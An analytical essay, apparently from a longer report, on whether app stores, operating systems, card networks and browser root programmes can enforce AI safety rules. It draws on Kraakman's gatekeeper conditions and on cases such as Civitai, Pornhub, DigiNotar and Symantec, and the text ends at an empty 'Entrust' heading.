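# Consumer distribution platforms as enforcers of AI safety rules

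## How distribution platforms control access, and when they make good enforcers

A distribution platform is an operating system, app store, browser or messaging service through which people obtain or use other companies' software. Anyone who uses a chatbot or an AI photo editor on a phone does so through at least one of these platforms, and usually several. Platform companies already set rules for this software on fraud, privacy and sexual content, among other things, and they can shut out developers who break them. That makes them candidates for enforcing AI safety rules too. *The Drive For Age Assurance Is Turning App Stores Into Childhood Regulators* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes lawmakers and parents' groups turning from individual apps to app stores and operating systems, which they treat as chokepoints that most suppliers must pass through and few companies control.

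Legal scholars call a company in this position a gatekeeper, meaning a party that can prevent someone else's misconduct by withholding access or cooperation. EU competition law uses the word more narrowly, for very large platforms that the European Commission has designated. Card networks have long acted as gatekeepers towards merchants, and browsers towards websites. Whether the same approach would work for AI depends first on what a platform can do to a product that breaks its rules.

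### The four kinds of platform and their reach

The operating system is the lowest layer. *SMS decision notice Google*, from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), defines it as the intermediary between a device's hardware and its software, without which no app runs. On Android, the definition includes the functions behind voice assistants, digital wallets and wireless connections. An app store lists, installs and updates apps written for that operating system. A browser opens websites, and its engine turns a page's code into something a person can read and click. A messaging service carries conversations between people and between people and businesses, so its operator decides which companies may offer a chatbot there.

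The CMA treats Google's operating system, store and browser as one "mobile platform" because they work together to connect users with content and services. This grouping matters for enforcement because a company that removes an AI app from its store may still display the same service in its browser.

Apple's reach is the easiest to document. Apple reported more than 2.5 billion active devices in January 2026 (Apple, 2026) and announced a new high in July without giving a figure (Apple, 2026). Its *2025 App Store Transparency Report* reports an average of 893 million weekly visitors to the store and a catalogue of 2.17 million apps. Android is larger in phones and was still ahead in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Android still dominates global smartphone sales* (Schoon, 2026). Google reported more than three billion active Android devices in 2021, and Meta reported a similar number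 of monthly WhatsApp users in 2025.

Apple and Google face little competition from other mobile platforms. In the UK, between 90 and 100% of mobile devices run on one of their platforms (CMA, 2025). According to SCL's *CMA confirms Apple and Google have strategic market status in mobile platforms* (2025), the CMA also found that users rarely switch between the two, businesses need to be on both, and AI is unlikely to end the companies' market power within five years.

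Their control over app distribution is less equal than those figures suggest. Kennedys' *The UK digital markets regime in action*, a law firm's analysis, describes the App Store as the only route to Apple users in the UK and Google Play as by far the main route to Android users. Google objects that most Android users also download apps from rival stores or from developers' own sites. Installing an app from outside the device maker's main store is called sideloading, and where it is common, a developer expelled from the store loses less. Control is weaker still on desktop computers, since Windows and macOS both run programs downloaded from the web.

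### The means of control

A store operator's control begins with requiring developers to identify themselves before it lists their apps. It can later close a developer's account, which in principle bans the person or company and not just one product. Apple closed 193,035 developer accounts in 2025, all but 333 of them for fraud. Developers appealed 10,127 times, and Apple restored 499 accounts. A banned developer can try again under another name, so the ban's effectiveness depends on how well the operator checks identity.

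The next control is app review, the check a store makes before it lists an app or an update. Apple reviewed 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected 2.1 million. Reviewers cited the "performance" section of the guidelines, which covers problems such as crashes and unfinished apps, in about 65% of rejections, and the safety section in about 7%. Michael Veale, a professor of technology law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, points to figures showing that an Apple reviewer has about 13 minutes per app. At that pace, nine million submissions would take almost two million hours a year. Staff checking apps for Samsung's store averaged six minutes, according to disclosures in a 2023 court case, and Veale says they usually do not open the app. This kind of check can catch a broken or plainly fraudulent app, but it is poorly suited to finding out how a chatbot behaves in its hundredth conversation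 with a lonely teenager, or after a server-side change, which a developer makes on its own computers without submitting a new version.

Age ratings and device permissions restrict an app without banning it. Developers typically fill in a questionnaire about their app's content, the store derives a rating from the answers, and parental controls use the rating to block or allow the download. The weak point is that developers can answer the questionnaire inaccurately. For permissions, the operating system can block an app's access to the camera, microphone, location or contacts until the user agrees. This technical control is more dependable than a promise in a contract because an app without the permission does not get the data. But the operating system cannot control what a developer does with a photograph after the user shares it.

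A platform that handles an app's payments has some control over the developer's income. The large stores have long required developers to sell digital goods through the store's own payment system, and have taken a commission. Competition authorities have challenged these terms. Digital Watch's *UK tightens grip on Apple and Google mobile power* reports that the EU fined Apple €500 million over its "anti-steering" rules, which limited developers' ability to direct customers to offers outside the app. As regulators weaken such requirements, a store loses some of its power to cut off income to an app that breaks its rules.

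A platform can also keep an app available but make it hard to find. About 464 million accounts search the App Store in an average week, but only about 164,000 apps, roughly one in thirteen, appear in the top ten results of at least 1,000 searches that week. A platform can lower an app's ranking without announcing it, and the developer may never learn why. Default placement also affects what people use, by favouring the software that comes with the device. In the UK, Apple's Safari has 80 to 90% of browser use on Apple's mobile devices, and Google's Chrome has 70 to 80% on Android. Some of that use may reflect the browsers' merits, but each company's browser dominates on its own system, which suggests that placement matters.

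Safety measures that change ranking or defaults are also the hardest to tell apart from self-preferencing, which means a platform treating its own products better than rivals'. In July 2026 the EU fined Google about $1 billion. *EU hits Google with another $1B fine* (Bonggolto, 2026) summarises the case as Google favouring its own services and blocking app alternatives. Google has also made voluntary commitments to the British regulator, the CMA, on app review, ranking and the use of data. These have been in force since 1 April 2026 (CMA, *Commitments made in respect of aspects of Google’s mobile platform*, 2026).

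Once people have installed an app, the platform has fewer options. It can refuse updates, which is a serious threat to a developer because Apple's devices download new versions automatically by default, at a rate of 46.6 billion updates a week. But this also penalizes users, who are left with the old version and any security flaws in it. The platform can also remove the app from the store, which stops new downloads, though existing copies usually keep working. Apple removed 166,899 apps in 2025. It attributes 90,608 of the removals to fraud and 72,271 to a clear-out of outdated apps. Only about 4,000 were removed for other reasons, including 360 for sexual content.

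Platforms exert the most control when they disable software on the device itself. Apple blocked 2.9 million attempts in a single month to install or launch apps from outside its store and the alternative marketplaces it has approved, according to Security Affairs' *Apple Blocks Over 2 Million Apps in 2025 Fraud Crackdown*. Two years before the App Store opened, Zittrain (2006) predicted in *A History of Online Gatekeeping* that as file-sharing networks stopped relying on central services that courts could shut down, aggrieved parties would ask software makers to recall or disable programs people had already installed.

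Browsers and messaging services have fewer tools. A browser maker can show a full-page warning, refuse a connection or withdraw an extension, but it does not review websites in advance. A messaging company can close an account or block a business from the interface its chatbot uses to send messages.

### Kraakman's conditions

Having the power to block an app does not settle whether a platform ought to answer for what the app does. The standard treatment of that problem is Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*. Reinier Kraakman, a legal scholar, was writing about accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and about employers who hire workers without papers. When should the law penalise such people for failing to withhold their cooperation? Kraakman gave four conditions, which Zittrain quotes from the paper:

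1. There is "serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter". A developer who is anonymous, abroad or penniless has little to fear from a fine. A large AI company with offices and assets is within reach of ordinary law, and the case for going through a platform is correspondingly weaker.
2. Private incentives to act as gatekeeper are "missing or inadequate". Fraud drives customers away from a store, so Apple hunts for it unprompted. An app that injures somebody who is not a customer may cost the store nothing and even earn it a commission.
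3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers". If the expelled developer can carry on through a website or a rival store, the condition fails, or holds only in part.
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper "to detect misconduct at reasonable cost". A false developer name is cheap to detect. A model's rare but dangerous answer may not be.

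Kraakman meant these as conditions for legal liability. Two of them, reliability and the cost of detection, affect whether enforcement can work at all, whoever wrote the rule. The other two, weak penalties and weak private incentives, are reasons for a legislature to compel a platform that would otherwise do nothing. A platform may satisfy one pair and not the other. Apple, for example, can very reliably shut an app out of its British store, but that alone is no reason to make Apple liable for the app.

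Kraakman also considered the burdens that fall on innocent third parties, and distinguished several roles for a gatekeeper, including bouncer and chaperone. A bouncer turns people away on simple criteria, while a chaperone has a long, close relationship with the client and can judge more complicated conduct. App stores are built as bouncers, but much of what people now want them to do about AI requires a chaperone.

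Liability rules can backfire by discouraging screening, as two early American cases in Zittrain's history show. In 1991 a court found the online service CompuServe not liable for a defamatory newsletter, partly because the court wrongly believed that CompuServe could not screen what people uploaded. In 1995 another court treated its rival Prodigy as a publisher because it did screen. Prodigy's screening thus left it more exposed to liability than CompuServe, until Congress overrode the ruling by statute. A law that held app stores liable for every AI app they had examined would likewise tempt them to examine less.

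The legal scholar Andrew Tuch raises a more general doubt in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Gatekeeper liability only supplements the liability of wrongdoers, so its defenders have to prove that the combination deters misconduct at lower cost than the alternatives. Tuch thinks this is difficult, if not impossible, to prove to a cautious policymaker's satisfaction. His objection is stronger against new liability than against rules that a platform already enforces.

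### Large firms as police

Accountants have a weakness as gatekeepers because the client who pays them can hire somebody else. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) examines an arrangement without that weakness, in which American regulators require very large companies to police the firms they deal with. Facebook has to monitor app developers' privacy safeguards, banks have to watch debt collectors and call centres for deceptive practices, and oil companies have to audit the operators of offshore platforms. Here the policed firm depends on the gatekeeper, whose main sanction is to stop doing business with it. For a small supplier, this can be ruinous.

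Such firms also tend to know more than a regulator and to have more staff. Facebook had recently hired thousands of compliance reviewers when the whole Federal Trade Commission, its main regulator, employed 1,100 people. But the threat to stop doing business is less effective when the offender has plenty of other customers, and Van Loo doubts that it works well between companies of similar power. It may therefore work less well for Apple against an AI developer with hundreds of millions of users, which is closer in power to Apple than to a call centre.

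The monitoring may also be for show. In one lawsuit, the Federal Trade Commission found that a company had sent a telemarketer written reprimands, then privately explained that it was covering itself "so nobody can say that I never told them lol". App stores also have financial reasons to be lenient. Veale observes that reviewers' pay depends on bringing in apps and keeping developers happy, and the CMA's *Annex B Profitability analysis* found that Google earns significant profits from its mobile platform, including the Play Store. A firm that inspects a supplier may also learn things it can use to compete with that supplier, so the supplier may hide what the inspector needs to see.

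Van Loo acknowledges that nobody knows how effective large firms are as external regulators. One study found that more frequent government inspections cut factory pollution by about three per cent, but no comparable study had tested enforcement by large firms.

Van Loo worries most about unaccountable power. A government agency in the United States must generally consult the public on new rules and answer requests for its records. A company that enforces rules on the agency's behalf does not have to do either, and courts rarely treat it as part of the government. Customers are unlikely to punish bad enforcement by leaving, because they seldom switch and can hardly judge the enforcement. Regulators may also come to prefer concentrated industries, because a dominant company is a stronger enforcer, and this puts the approach in conflict with competition law. Van Loo's main remedy is for a public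 agency to supervise the enforcer.

Apple's figures tell outsiders little about whether its app removals are correct. Developers appealed 26,305 removals in 2025, and Apple reversed 423, or 1.6%. Apple explains the low rate by saying that most of the apps were illegal or fraudulent. That may well be right, but a careless appeals process would also produce a low rate. IBTimes UK's *Apple's App Store released its annual report* notes that the company publishes no error rate.

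Governments can use the same controls for purposes unrelated to safety. Apple removed seven apps in Russia in 2022 and 1,213 in 2025, according to Meduza's *Apple removed 1,213 apps at Russia's internet regulator's request in 2025* (2026). Meduza cites an assessment by the investigative outlet iStories that most were VPN services, which people use to get around censorship.

### Whose rule, and which safety

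Some of a platform's rules, like those Russia demands, are legal duties imposed by a statute, regulator or court. Most store guidelines are the company's own choice, and it can drop them as freely as it adopted them. Officials can also apply informal pressure, which falls between the two: they try to get a company to act through requests or threats, without a legal order. The source of a rule determines who can object to it. A developer can challenge a statute in court and can sometimes fight a company's own rule under competition law. Informal pressure is harder to contest or even detect, because the company may record a removal that follows an official's phone call as ordinary enforcement of its guidelines.

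The term "AI safety" also covers at least three kinds of harm, and a platform's incentives differ for each. The first is harm to the user, as when a companion chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm. Here the injured person is the platform's own customer. The second is harm to other people, as when someone uses an app to make a fake nude of a classmate. Here the customer is the wrongdoer, and the victim may have no dealings with the platform. The third is large-scale danger from capable models, such as help with a biological weapon or an AI system that escapes its developers' control. With the most capable models, this danger can arise inside the developer's data centre, before app stores have anything to review.

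Four questions help apply this analysis to a particular case. Did the platform set the rule itself, did the law require it, or did an official pressure the platform? Could anyone check compliance with no more expense or effort than the platform would accept, and keep checking after the first approval? Could the target still reach users through a website, a rival store or a copy already on the phone? Did enforcement lose the platform commissions or users, or get it into trouble with competition authorities, or did the platform profit from the rule?

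## Card networks: adult sites, game stores and Civitai

Visa and Mastercard do not distribute software, but few websites can sell to the Western public without them, and for years they have cut off sellers who break their rules. Researchers have measured the effect of these cutoffs in an unusually direct way, by buying from illicit sellers, tracing the money and watching what the sellers did when they lost their accounts.

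### From the network to the merchant

A card payment involves at least five parties. The cardholder has a card from an issuing bank. The merchant has an account with an acquiring bank, which collects the money for the merchant. The card network passes the acquiring bank's request for approval to the issuing bank and returns the answer. Many merchants also use a payment processor, a company such as Stripe that connects websites to the card system and often manages the merchant's whole relationship with it.

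The network usually has a contract with the merchant's acquiring bank, not with the merchant, and enforces its rules through the bank. According to Krebs on Security (2012), a news site about computer crime, the contracts forbid merchants to sell anything illegal in the buyer's country. When somebody complains, the network warns the bank and tells it what fines may follow. The bank investigates, then has to contest the complaint, stop the sales or pay escalating fines. As a last resort, the network can take away the bank's right to open merchant accounts, according to *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012).

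Banks also have their own money at stake, because the acquiring bank must cover disputed charges if the merchant has vanished. Risky merchants may therefore pay 10% or more of each sale in fees, while an ordinary shop might pay under 2%. Their banks commonly hold back a tenth of their revenue for three to six months, and a merchant that loses its account can lose this reserve too. A bank or processor therefore has reason to be stricter than the network requires, since the fees from one troublesome merchant rarely justify a dispute with Visa.

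### Sellers of pills and pirated software

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues studied which services behind junk email would be hardest for the sellers to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010 and linked the shops selling medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software to 45 sales programmes, which ran the shops and paid spammers a commission. The researchers then tried to buy from them 120 times. Visa's system authorised 76 purchases, and records from the researchers' card issuer identified the acquiring bank in each.

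Only 13 banks appeared in those records, and three of them served the shops behind more than 95% of the spam. That percentage counts emails, not sales, so it may misstate the banks' share of the trade. The argument also depended on how hard banks were to replace. A single Russian company had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains, but a seller could replace a domain within minutes for about a dollar. A new merchant account took days or weeks, and the researchers could not find a provider that would open one in under five days. They kept buying for four months, and although many programmes changed banks in that time, only one new bank appeared.

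Levchenko and colleagues concluded that any pressure the networks applied at that time was too weak to stop the trade. In 2011 Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeit goods and raised its fines. In talks involving the White House, the networks had also agreed with brand owners on a faster way to handle complaints. A brand owner could now make a test purchase, identify the account that received the money and ask the network to act against the bank.

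McCoy and colleagues followed 40 programmes over two years, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling pirated software, and completed 429 of the 676 orders they attempted. The orders went through 30 banks. They also obtained the dates of about 170 complaints against more than 25 programmes. In all but a handful of cases, the account named in a complaint disappeared within 30 days. The table shows what happened when they next tried to buy from a programme after one of its accounts had gone out of use.

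| Next purchase | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint, medicines (32) | Complaint, software (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 67 (36%) | 3 (9%) | 2 (13%) |
| Went through a different bank | 84 (45%) | 25 (78%) | 8 (50%) |
| Failed | 34 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 6 (38%) |

Complaints about medicine sellers usually drove them to another bank rather than out of business. The move was expensive because the old bank often kept a reserve that could exceed $1 million. The software sample is small, but other evidence supports it. One large software company complained about every programme that sold its products and about each new account they opened. Programmes told their sellers to stop sending customers, and a member of a Russian-language forum wrote that all of them had closed. The complaints seem to have worked because the company persisted, so any bank that took on one of these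 sellers could expect a complaint within weeks.

The sellers adapted. Only a brand's owner could complain about sales of that brand, so two software programmes kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products. Pharmacies began to disguise their sales. In 2010 about 90% of their transactions carried the correct code for medicines, but by mid-2012 nearly 70% carried a false one, such as the code for groceries. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Others demanded identity documents to keep out investigators. This also drove away customers, and one affiliate reported completing only about a tenth of his orders. By 2016, according to McCoy (2016), rogue processors were sharing blacklists of suspected test buyers. Some orders in the earlier study may therefore have failed because the seller recognised the researchers.

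Switching to other kinds of payment worked less well. Software sellers who tried PayPal and Bitcoin failed to keep their businesses going. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) found a similar result in the leaked customer database of vDOS, a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. After researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal, vDOS turned to Bitcoin, but customers who had used regulated payments were unlikely to switch.

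A gatekeeper was well placed to police these sales because the goods were illegal in the buyer's country, the brand owners had a motive to complain, and a test purchase costing a few tens of dollars could expose the seller. That is close to what Kraakman meant by detection at reasonable cost. Sexual material is harder to police this way because a video of consenting adults and a video of a rape may look alike to the buyer.

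### Pornhub, Steam and itch.io

On 4 December 2020, the *New York Times* columnist Nicholas Kristof described videos of child rape and other abuse on Pornhub, a popular site where anyone could upload videos. Six days later, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on the site. Pornhub had already limited new uploads to verified users, and it now deleted all videos from unverified users, about ten million, which was most of its library.

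Pornhub's deletion of videos shows how much a website will do to get card payments back. The number deleted doesn't show how many were abusive, because Pornhub chose them by whether it had verified the uploader and so removed lawful amateur videos too. The site stayed online and continued to earn money from advertising.

In 2021 Mastercard turned the episode into a general rule. Since October of that year, the acquiring bank of a site that sells adult content has had to certify that the site checks the age and identity of the people who upload material and of those who appear in it. The site must also document their consent, review material before publishing it and resolve complaints about illegal content within seven business days. Mastercard does not have to review any videos itself, so the rule's effectiveness depends on how well the bank checks the site. Even so, the rule addresses the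 actual harm, the lack of consent, while allowing sites that can afford to comply to keep selling lawful pornography.

Other companies in the payment chain have set less precise rules. Stripe prohibits sex work, and Mike Stabile of the Free Speech Coalition, an adult industry group, told 404 Media that this pushes sex workers towards payment systems that take much more of their income. The American Civil Liberties Union has asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Mastercard for discrimination against sex workers. Stripe also dropped WishTender, a wish-list site for creators, and 404 Media found that Stripe had recently added "fetish services" to its list of banned businesses. WishTender found another provider. Sellers of lawful material can often do that, but they may pay more for the same service.

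The same pressure reached video games in July 2025. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, published an open letter asking payment companies to stop serving stores that sold games about rape, incest and child sexual abuse. The letter targeted Steam, the largest store for PC games, and the much smaller itch.io. Within days Valve, which owns Steam, removed a large number of adult games and banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks. On 24 July itch.io hid everything tagged as adult from its search and browsing pages, including free games. It restored the free games about a week later.

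Mastercard said on 1 August that it had not evaluated any game or required any restriction, and that it allowed all lawful purchases but expected merchants to prevent unlawful ones. Valve replied that Mastercard had not contacted it directly, but that Valve's payment processors had rejected its policy of selling any legal game and had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that might damage the Mastercard brand. Both accounts can be true, because the rule lets Mastercard decide what harms its reputation. A cautious processor therefore has to guess what Mastercard would object to, and it loses little by guessing too strictly.

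### Civitai

Civitai is a website where people share AI models that generate images. Many of these models are small add-on files, called LoRAs, that teach a general model a particular style, act or face. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) puts the site's audience at 12 to 13 million visitors a month in late 2024. Civitai earned money partly by selling Buzz, a virtual currency that users spent on generating images and on "bounties", paid requests for a model or image.

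Ghosh and colleagues examined 4,847 bounties posted on Civitai between October 2023 and January 2025. Of these, 43% involved mature content, judging by the site's ratings of the example pictures. The researchers confirmed that 323 bounties requested images or models of real people, mostly female celebrities. Only 24 of those 323 came with mature example pictures, but a model trained on someone's face can later produce images of any kind. Some users openly requested explicit deepfakes, although the site's rules already prohibited them. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted more than 34,000 downloadable models of real people, most of them on Civitai, which is a far larger supply than the bounties suggest.

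In January 2025, according to Civitai (2025), payment processors told the company to remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments. Civitai tried to bargain by removing some of it. On 23 April, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, the company banned depictions of incest, self-harm and certain fetishes, stopped people from earning money with images of real people, and made those images harder to find.

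The processor left anyway, on 22 May, a day earlier than it had said. Civitai told users in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that the April changes had been necessary just to start discussions with specialist processors. Within days it banned all models and images of real people. Civitai attributed the ban partly to new laws in the United States and Europe, but also called it "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners", in a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

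Losing card payments hurt the company but did not close it. The number of people buying Buzz fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September, while Civitai tried gift cards and cryptocurrency. In August it launched Civitai Green, a filtered view of the site without sexual content, and in October it made this a separate platform that takes cards through Stripe. The main site kept its sexual content and its alternative payment methods, but users could no longer generate sexual images with the free Buzz they earned. Civitai was still adding features every week in November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026).

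Victims of deepfakes benefited from this pressure because the biggest public source of models of real people stopped offering them, which years of complaints had not achieved. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, a similar site, temporarily restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same pressure, so people could not simply move there. But the processors required the removal of all sexual content in exchange for full card service. They treated a sexual drawing of an invented adult the same as a fake nude of an actress, and the ban on real people did not bring cards back to the main site.

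Many of the banned models survived because users had downloaded them from Civitai. More than 5,000 soon reappeared on Hugging Face, a much larger host of AI models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes this as an organised effort to archive them. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) points out that later bans cannot remove copies stored on people's own computers.

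In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) measured this movement on a larger scale. Across eight sites, they identified 23,947 image models with descriptions advertising uses that at least one major site prohibits or restricts. CivArchive, an index that publishes no content policy, added a large number of entries for Civitai models on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai's first rule change. About 12% of all the models in the study remained available on CivArchive after their original site had banned them. New models advertising such uses kept arriving on Civitai at almost the same rate, with 451 in April and 446 in May. But the study's definition is broad enough to include ordinary nudity and copyrighted cartoon characters. Only 935 of the models advertised the likeness of a real person, so the steady total does not show that the ban on real people failed.

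Card networks could put pressure on Civitai because it was a business with customers, staff and server bills. They have much less leverage over CivArchive, where volunteers copy the files and downloads are free. Other companies have more control over the archive, including Hugging Face, which hosts most of its backup copies. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 model files there to 424 accounts. Hugging Face could delete those files and close the accounts, though users could upload the files again elsewhere.

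### Requests from officials, and the objection to them

In a letter dated 22 August 2025, the attorneys general of 47 US states and territories urged Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Apple Pay and Google Pay to "be more aggressive" in withdrawing payment services from sites and tools that create or distribute nonconsensual sexual deepfakes (Payment Expert, 2025). Some of these sites displayed the companies' logos at checkout. Apple and Google also collect payments for undressing apps through their own app stores.

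The National Association of Attorneys General describes the letters as a request for information and a commitment, and says the signatories respect the constitutional protection of speech. South Carolina's attorney general was blunter in his release, *Attorney General Alan Wilson demands payment platforms stop enabling predators* (2025), which warns the companies of "potential legal consequences" if they do not act. The letters are informal government pressure, with no order for anyone to challenge in court.

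Officials also use this method for other goods. The law firm Steptoe calls it an established tool of state attorneys general and cites 11 who supported a separate merchant code for gun shops, which would make firearm sales easier to track. In April 2026 the California Attorney General and others sent similar letters to nine financial companies about illegal e-cigarette sales and asked for answers within 15 days. They modeled this effort on a partnership with card companies in the early 2000s against online cigarette sales to minors.

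The standard objection to enforcement through payment companies comes from Operation Choke Point, which the US Department of Justice began in 2013 to investigate banks and payment processors that served fraudulent merchants, especially payday lenders. Bank regulators had also published lists of high-risk merchants that included both scams and lawful trades such as ammunition, tobacco and pornography. Critics accused the government of frightening banks into dropping businesses that Congress had never banned. Defenders answered that the department was pursuing fraud and that banks had overreacted. The department ended the programme in 2017. The defenders' answer does not help a lawful merchant whose bank has dropped it. If banks predictably overreact, officials can suppress a lawful trade without saying that they want to.

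President Trump revived the complaint in an executive order on fair banking, signed on 7 August 2025. He told federal regulators to stop treating "reputation risk" as a reason for banks to avoid a customer, and to identify banks that had refused service because of a customer's politics, religion or lawful business. The order is directed mainly at banks and their regulators, but the brand-damage rule that Valve's processors cited is Mastercard's. An acquiring bank's contract may therefore require it to protect Mastercard's reputation even when its regulator tells it to ignore reputation risk.

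The card networks say, as Mastercard did over the games, that they act against illegality and require safeguards where the risk of it is high. That is a good defence of the 2021 rule on proof of consent and of closing an account that sells fake nudes of real people where the law forbids them, but a poor one of the demand that Civitai remove all sexual content, most of which involved no real person. The attorneys general sent their letters fifteen days after the order. A payment company can satisfy both the letters and the order by cutting off only the unlawful material, but somebody then has to check each site for consent, and a processor can avoid that expense by refusing the whole category.

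## Browsers and website certificates

Browser makers already require certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites, to pass an outside audit to gain access to users. Some people want app stores to require the same of AI developers. Browser makers have expelled several certificate authorities, including the largest commercial one, and have published their reasons.

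### How a browser decides whom to trust

When a customer opens a bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the bank and not someone intercepting the connection. The website presents a certificate, a small file that ties its address to a cryptographic key. Anyone can make one, so browsers accept only certificates signed by a certificate authority, whose job is to check that the applicant controls the address. According to *When a Certificate Authority Loses Public Trust*, a guide by the hosting company ITLDC, the browser follows the signatures from one certificate to the next until it reaches a "root" certificate on its own list. If it finds none, it shows a warning instead of the page, and few banks could tolerate that for even a day.

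Any listed authority can issue a certificate for any website. Even if a bank buys its certificate from a careful authority, a careless one might give a thief a certificate in the bank's name. Browser makers therefore cannot leave the choice of authorities to the websites that buy certificates.

A root programme is a browser's or operating system's list of trusted authorities and the rules for staying on it. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, run the main ones. The common rules are the Baseline Requirements of the CA/Browser Forum, an association of authorities and browser makers. These rules cover identity checks, certificate contents, key handling and operational security, according to AppViewX's *How Does Google Chrome Make The Decision To Distrust A Certificate Authority*. An outside auditor must examine each authority every year.

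Google and Mozilla also require authorities to report their own mistakes on Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker, where anyone can question them, according to Censys' *How the removal of Entrust from Chrome’s Root Store will Affect the Internet*. Outsiders can find mistakes themselves because authorities submit new certificates to public logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which the authority usually includes in the certificate. Browsers can use these timestamps to distrust an authority in stages, rejecting certificates logged after a certain date while still accepting older ones.

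To stay on the list, a certificate authority must do more than pass the audit. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) explains that Chrome's policy requires each authority to bring users more value than risk. Google decides when an authority no longer meets that requirement.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a small Dutch certificate authority that served websites and the Dutch government. In *Black Tulip* (2012), Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues at the security firm Fox-IT reconstructed how an intruder entered DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011 and issued a first false certificate on 10 July. Staff noticed on 19 July, after they repaired a routine test that had stopped working. The company revoked the false certificates it could find and hired a security firm, but did not tell Mozilla.

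They had missed a certificate covering Google's web addresses. In August someone used it to intercept connections from about 300,000 IP addresses, 95% of them in Iran, which may have exposed people's emails and passwords. The attack was discovered because Chrome had an extra check for Google's own sites. It warned a user in Iran, who posted the warning on a Google forum on 28 August.

Mozilla removed DigiNotar from its list within days. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons: DigiNotar had kept quiet for six weeks, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and attackers were using them. Fox-IT eventually identified 531, but the intruder had tampered with the logs, so there might have been more. Microsoft also removed DigiNotar, according to US-CERT's *Fraudulent DigiNotar SSL Certificate* (2011). Mozilla at first exempted the certificates DigiNotar issued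 for public services, at the Dutch government's request. It dropped the exemption when the government withdrew its assurance that they were safe. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

Mozilla contrasted DigiNotar with Comodo, an authority that had suffered a similar attack earlier that year. Comodo reported the false certificates at once, and Mozilla blocked only those certificates. This gave other authorities a reason to report breaches. But Comodo was also much larger than DigiNotar, and removing it would have broken far more websites, so it is unclear from these two cases how much Comodo's honesty influenced Mozilla's decision.

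DigiNotar had passed its periodic audits. In its December 2008 report on DigiNotar, signed by de Bruijn (2008), PricewaterhouseCoopers warned that errors might go undetected and that its conclusions might not hold in later periods. After the attack, Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, reported that one weak password gave access to all the certificate servers, that the public web servers ran outdated software, and that the servers his team examined had no antivirus protection. Schultze (2011), in *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, asked on Mozilla's policy forum what would happen to the auditor. The question was fair because a certificate authority picks and pays its own auditor.

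### Symantec

Symantec was the largest commercial authority, with brands including VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust. It was one of three companies that together had issued about three-quarters of the certificates on the public web in the first half of the 2010s. In January 2017 a post on a Mozilla forum drew attention to some questionable Symantec certificates. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) reports that the investigation found Symantec had let several outside organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time that their security was deficient.

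Google and Symantec even disagreed about how many certificates Symantec had wrongly issued. Google's count rose from 127 to at least 30,000, according to Fordham University's *Google slaps Symantec for sloppy certs, slow show of SNAFUs* (2017), a repost of a news story. The larger figure included certificates from outside organisations whose checks Google no longer trusted. Symantec objected strongly, as CircleID (2017) reported, and maintained that it had wrongly issued only the 127.

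Removing Symantec overnight would have put warnings on a large part of the web. In March 2017 Google proposed a gradual distrust instead, to balance security against the risk of breaking websites. Chrome would accept Symantec certificates with a lifetime of up to 33 months at first, and would lower the limit over six versions to nine months. After months of public argument, Google settled on a slower plan with fixed dates:

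| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2017 | Another company's systems take over the issuing of new certificates |
| April 2018 (Chrome 66) | Chrome rejects Symantec certificates from before June 2016 |
| October 2018 (Chrome 70) | Chrome rejects nearly all certificates from Symantec's old systems |

Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, instead of rebuilding it. DigiCert offered customers free replacement certificates, but many websites did nothing. In July 2018, 3.5% of the million most popular sites still had certificates that were about to stop working, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mozilla Delay Distrust with Continued Symantec Certificate Use*. By October the figure was still above 1%, or more than 10,000 sites. Mozilla announced in *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* (2018) that Firefox would wait to reject the certificates, while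 Chrome went ahead, as The Register (2018) reported.

Browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates within days and Symantec's after 21 months. They acted faster against DigiNotar partly because Mozilla knew its certificates had been used in attacks. But Symantec clearly got more time because of its size, and its customers got a replacement service before the old one ended.

### Entrust

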